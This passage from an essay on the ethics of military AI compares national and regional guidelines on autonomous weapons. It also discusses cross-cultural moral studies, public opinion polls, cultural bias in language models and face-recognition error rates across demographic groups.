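Three regional meetings went further, each calling for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons. Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica in February 2023, the Caribbean Community in Trinidad that September, and West African states in Sierra Leone in April 2024. The Trinidad conference focused on the human impacts of these weapons, and their spread to criminals is an obvious worry for governments whose main security problem is gangs with smuggled guns. Pope Francis told G7 leaders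 in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

| Text | Main values | Human role | Who shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2021 | Rights, dignity, diversity, the environment | Humans decide on life and death, under public oversight | Member states, after public consultation |
| REAIM, 2024 and 2026 | Peace, international law, responsibility | "Appropriate" involvement | States, with experts and companies at the summits |
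| China, 2021 and 2022 | Common human values, strategic stability | Human control, with a narrow ban | The government |
| India, 2024 | Reliability, safety, transparency, fairness, privacy | No separate principle | The defence ministry and armed forces |
| Japan, 2025 | Legality, human responsibility, safety | Human involvement in lethal weapons | The defence ministry |
| Regional declarations, 2023 and 2024 | Humanitarian law, human rights, peace | Human control, secured by treaty | Governments, with campaigners present |
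| Holy See, 2024 | Dignity | Only humans may choose to kill | Church leaders |

The Indian and Japanese texts mostly help the people who build, test and operate the equipment, while the Holy See and the regional meetings begin with the concerns of people who might die. Few of the texts explain what to do when these interests conflict, although UNESCO's members admitted that their values may clash and asked for each case to be judged individually.

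### What the Moral Machine measured

Values differ between countries. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Each dilemma had two outcomes, such as hitting two elderly pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing a child in the car. The dilemmas varied in features such as the characters' age, sex, number, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

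The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, it was

Δ = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

If visitors spared the young characters 75 percent of the time and the old ones 25 percent, Δ would be 0.5. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their average preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin American countries and places with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

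The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they were not representative of their countries. They also had to favour some characters over others. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that most people chose to treat the characters equally when they had that option.

The study is even less useful for war. Its scenarios specified who everybody was and what would happen to them, whereas a commander may not know whether a man is a fighter, and can often wait to find out. Above all, visitors decided what the machine should do, but nobody asked them whether a machine should be making the decision, so the three clusters don't show which countries want a human in the loop.

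Machines can also reflect the values of particular societies because of their training data. Mohammad Atari and colleagues tested this in *Which Humans?* (2023) by giving OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, which about 94,000 people in 65 countries had answered. The less a country resembled the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). An officer who asks such a model whether a crowd looks threatening might get an answer based on American ideas of how crowds normally behave.

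That result is dated, since it concerns models from 2023. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues found that five OpenAI models leaned similarly towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they told the newer models to answer as a person from a given country would, the answers moved closer to those of real people there for 71 to 81 percent of countries. In 2025, Ariba Khan and colleagues found that such results can change with the format of the question. A model that does well on a questionnaire about Yemeni values may therefore still misinterpret a street scene in Yemen.

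### Polls on AI and weapons

Recent surveys have asked about human control more directly. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country.

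The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in overall support lies between countries:

variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within them) = 0.048

A little under 5 percent of the variation lies between countries. On the seven-point scale, the typical spread is about 0.3 points between national averages and 1.25 points between people in the same country. Two people from Munich may easily disagree more than the average German and the average Chinese person. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports a similar result for worries about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery in 29 countries, with 5 to 7 percent of the variation lying between countries.

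Countries still matter despite the small share, because governments respond to majorities and a small shift in the average can create one. The survey also left out Russia, India, Japan, Israel and people in active war zones. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment included Russia and Japan, but it measured how people use advice. Jungherr and colleagues are also inconsistent about the midpoint of their scale, which runs from 1 to 7. They first put it at 3.5, but it is 4. British respondents rated the autonomous defence system 3.89 on average, which is mild support if the midpoint is 3.5 and mild opposition if it is 4.

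In a five-country poll by the British firm Public First, 33 percent of Germans would let AI make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, more than in Britain, France, the United States or Canada. The share who wanted humans to decide ranged from 47 percent in Germany to 57 percent in Britain, according to a summary of the *Politico* poll in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*.

Opinion within one country can vary more than that. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, found that 58 percent of Democrats but 43 percent of Republicans would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

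Answers also depend on the wording and the circumstances. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an American advocacy group commissioned, 75 percent agreed that lethal decisions should involve meaningful human judgment. But 29 percent agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to take a life without a human making the final decision, so at least 4 percent agreed with both statements. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed once respondents imagined a rival country working on them. Many people apparently hold both a value and a fear, and which one the question brings to mind affects their answer.

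### Whether culture explains the guidelines

Countries with similar values often don't support similar guidelines, which suggests that culture isn't the main reason guidelines differ. Japan and Pakistan endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, but Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which belong to the same Moral Machine cluster, are not on the list of signatories. The signatories also include Germany, Japan and Chile, one from each cluster.

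The United States endorsed the Seoul text in September 2024 but declined to endorse the next one in February 2026. Its government had changed in those seventeen months, but American moral culture is unlikely to have changed much. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that tension between Washington and its European allies made some other countries hesitate to sign as well.

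Strategic interest explains more than culture does. Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013. India, its richer and better-armed rival, voted against a UN resolution on them in 2023. The two countries share much of their history and culture, but India has more to lose from a ban. In Britain, where public support for human decisions was highest in the five-country poll, defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

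Military capability matters too. Most Caribbean and West African states build no autonomous weapons, so a treaty would protect them and require them to give up little. That doesn't make their appeals to humanity insincere. Culture is a poor explanation for their support. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that Nigerians had the most positive view of AI's effect on society in a 15-country poll. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more benefit in AI also accept more military uses of it. Nigeria's public might therefore be fairly relaxed about military AI, yet Nigeria belongs to the group of states that asked for a treaty in Sierra Leone.

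Legal tradition helps explain the form a text takes. Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region by treaty in 1967, and West African governments adopted a binding convention on small arms in 2006, so it was natural for both to request a treaty. Japan could build autonomous weapons but has renounced fully autonomous lethal ones, which is consistent with the restrictions its constitution has placed on its armed forces since 1947.

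Culture seems to affect the reasons for the rules more than the rules themselves. UNESCO's members wrote that every human "belongs to a greater whole", which is close to the southern African idea of ubuntu, that a person is a person through other people. The Holy See reasons from a doctrine about the human person. Both lead to rules close to one that Japanese defence officials reached without either idea. In China, the army serves the Communist Party, so whether a machine is under control is partly a question about the Party's authority. Lucas and colleagues say Mark Metcalf's essay in their collection shows how deeply political the military ethics of AI is in China.

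### One minimum or many standards

One argument for a universal minimum is that a drone's target usually lives in a different country from its operator. If each state followed only its own standard, a civilian's protection would depend on which state was flying the drone. That is hard to reconcile with equal human worth, which nearly all these texts affirm. A minimum would also help allies who share targeting software, because a commander could assume that the people who prepared a recommendation had followed at least the same basic rules.

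The main objection to a minimum standard is that whoever writes it will present local values as universal. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, asked the 2026 summit for a framework built on "ethical values", according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), and most of the countries that then signed were European. But people can agree on a rule for different reasons. A Catholic may oppose machines that choose to kill because they violate human dignity, a Pakistani general because India might build better ones, and a lawyer because nobody could be tried for the killings. A narrow rule, such as the Red Cross proposal to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, requires far less agreement on values than a full list of them would.

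One argument for local standards is that the same behaviour means different things in different places. In July 2002 American aircraft attacked a wedding party in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and killed dozens of people. The Americans said they had come under anti-aircraft fire, while Afghan officials said guests had been shooting into the air to celebrate. A model that learned to recognise hostile fire somewhere else could repeatedly mistake celebratory gunfire for an attack. People may also be more willing to accept rules from institutions they trust. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries and found that they trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China.

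The "local" norms are seldom those of the people under the drone. They may be the standards of the attacking state, or of a government that wants to watch its own minorities. The Chinese request to observe "national or regional" norms does not specify whose norms count when one country's weapon is used in another.

Local knowledge and local standards should therefore carry different weight. Knowledge of Afghan weddings makes an attack less likely to hit the wrong people, and no universal rule can supply that knowledge. A local standard can reasonably add protection, but one that gives less protection to people who had no part in setting it is much harder to justify. UNESCO's members made a similar distinction when they let individuals and groups define a good quality of life for themselves, as long as nobody's rights are violated.

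### People outside the loop and the drafting room

A civilian who lives next to a target is out of the loop in the everyday sense, and usually doesn't know that anyone is planning an attack. UNESCO's members want people to have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to an official who can correct it. European air passengers can at least go to court. Human Rights Watch demands prosecutions and reparations for unlawful attacks, but these come after people have died.

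Civilians come closest to having a say before a strike through notification systems, in which aid organisations give an army the locations of their buildings and vehicles. Such a system failed on 1 April 2024, when Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, although the charity had coordinated the convoy's route with the army. A notification helps only if it reaches the person who approves the strike, and families without a charity to act for them normally have nobody to notify.

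Such people are mostly missing from the earlier stages too. UNESCO's online consultation reached only people with an internet connection and time to reply. Heijnen and colleagues give regulators, subject experts and manufacturers as examples of people to involve besides the armed forces, but not the residents of the street outside the gate. An army can hardly ask an enemy's population to comment on its targeting software, but it could ask refugees, aid workers or emigrants from the region what ordinary life there looks like from above.

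Face recognition can work less well for people whom the data leave out. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often if the faces were Asian or African American than if they were white. Some programs from Asian developers did not have this problem with Asian faces, which suggests the training data were a large part of the cause. Both studies are old, and the best programs have improved since.

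If a border camera wrongly matches 0.1 percent of innocent travellers from one group and 1 percent from another, officers will stop 100 people out of every 100,000 in the first group and 1,000 out of every 100,000 in the second. The agency could even out the stops by setting a higher match threshold for the second group, but it would then miss more real suspects in that group and treat travellers differently by race, which the law may forbid. Better training data would reduce the errors without either problem.

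Gender bias in targeting can work against men. According to the officers, the Lavender reviewers mainly checked that a name belonged to a man, which treats being male as evidence of being a fighter. Human Rights Watch also warns of different effects on people with disabilities. For example, a deaf man who keeps walking after a shouted order may look defiant both on camera and to a soldier.

Expertise is unevenly distributed as well. *Still Behind the Curve* (2019), a UNIDIR study, found that women made up only about a third of the diplomats at large disarmament meetings. In the collection by Lucas and colleagues, Kelly Fisher argues that armed forces should take gender into account in training and policy, partly because of stereotypes about cyber engineers. If colleagues take a woman's technical warning less seriously because of these stereotypes, they may lose the information in it. Women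 on a team, and people from the region where the system will be used, need the authority to change the labels and the threshold, because their presence alone will not correct a biased data set. Testers also need to publish the error rate for each group so that outsiders can see whether it has fallen.
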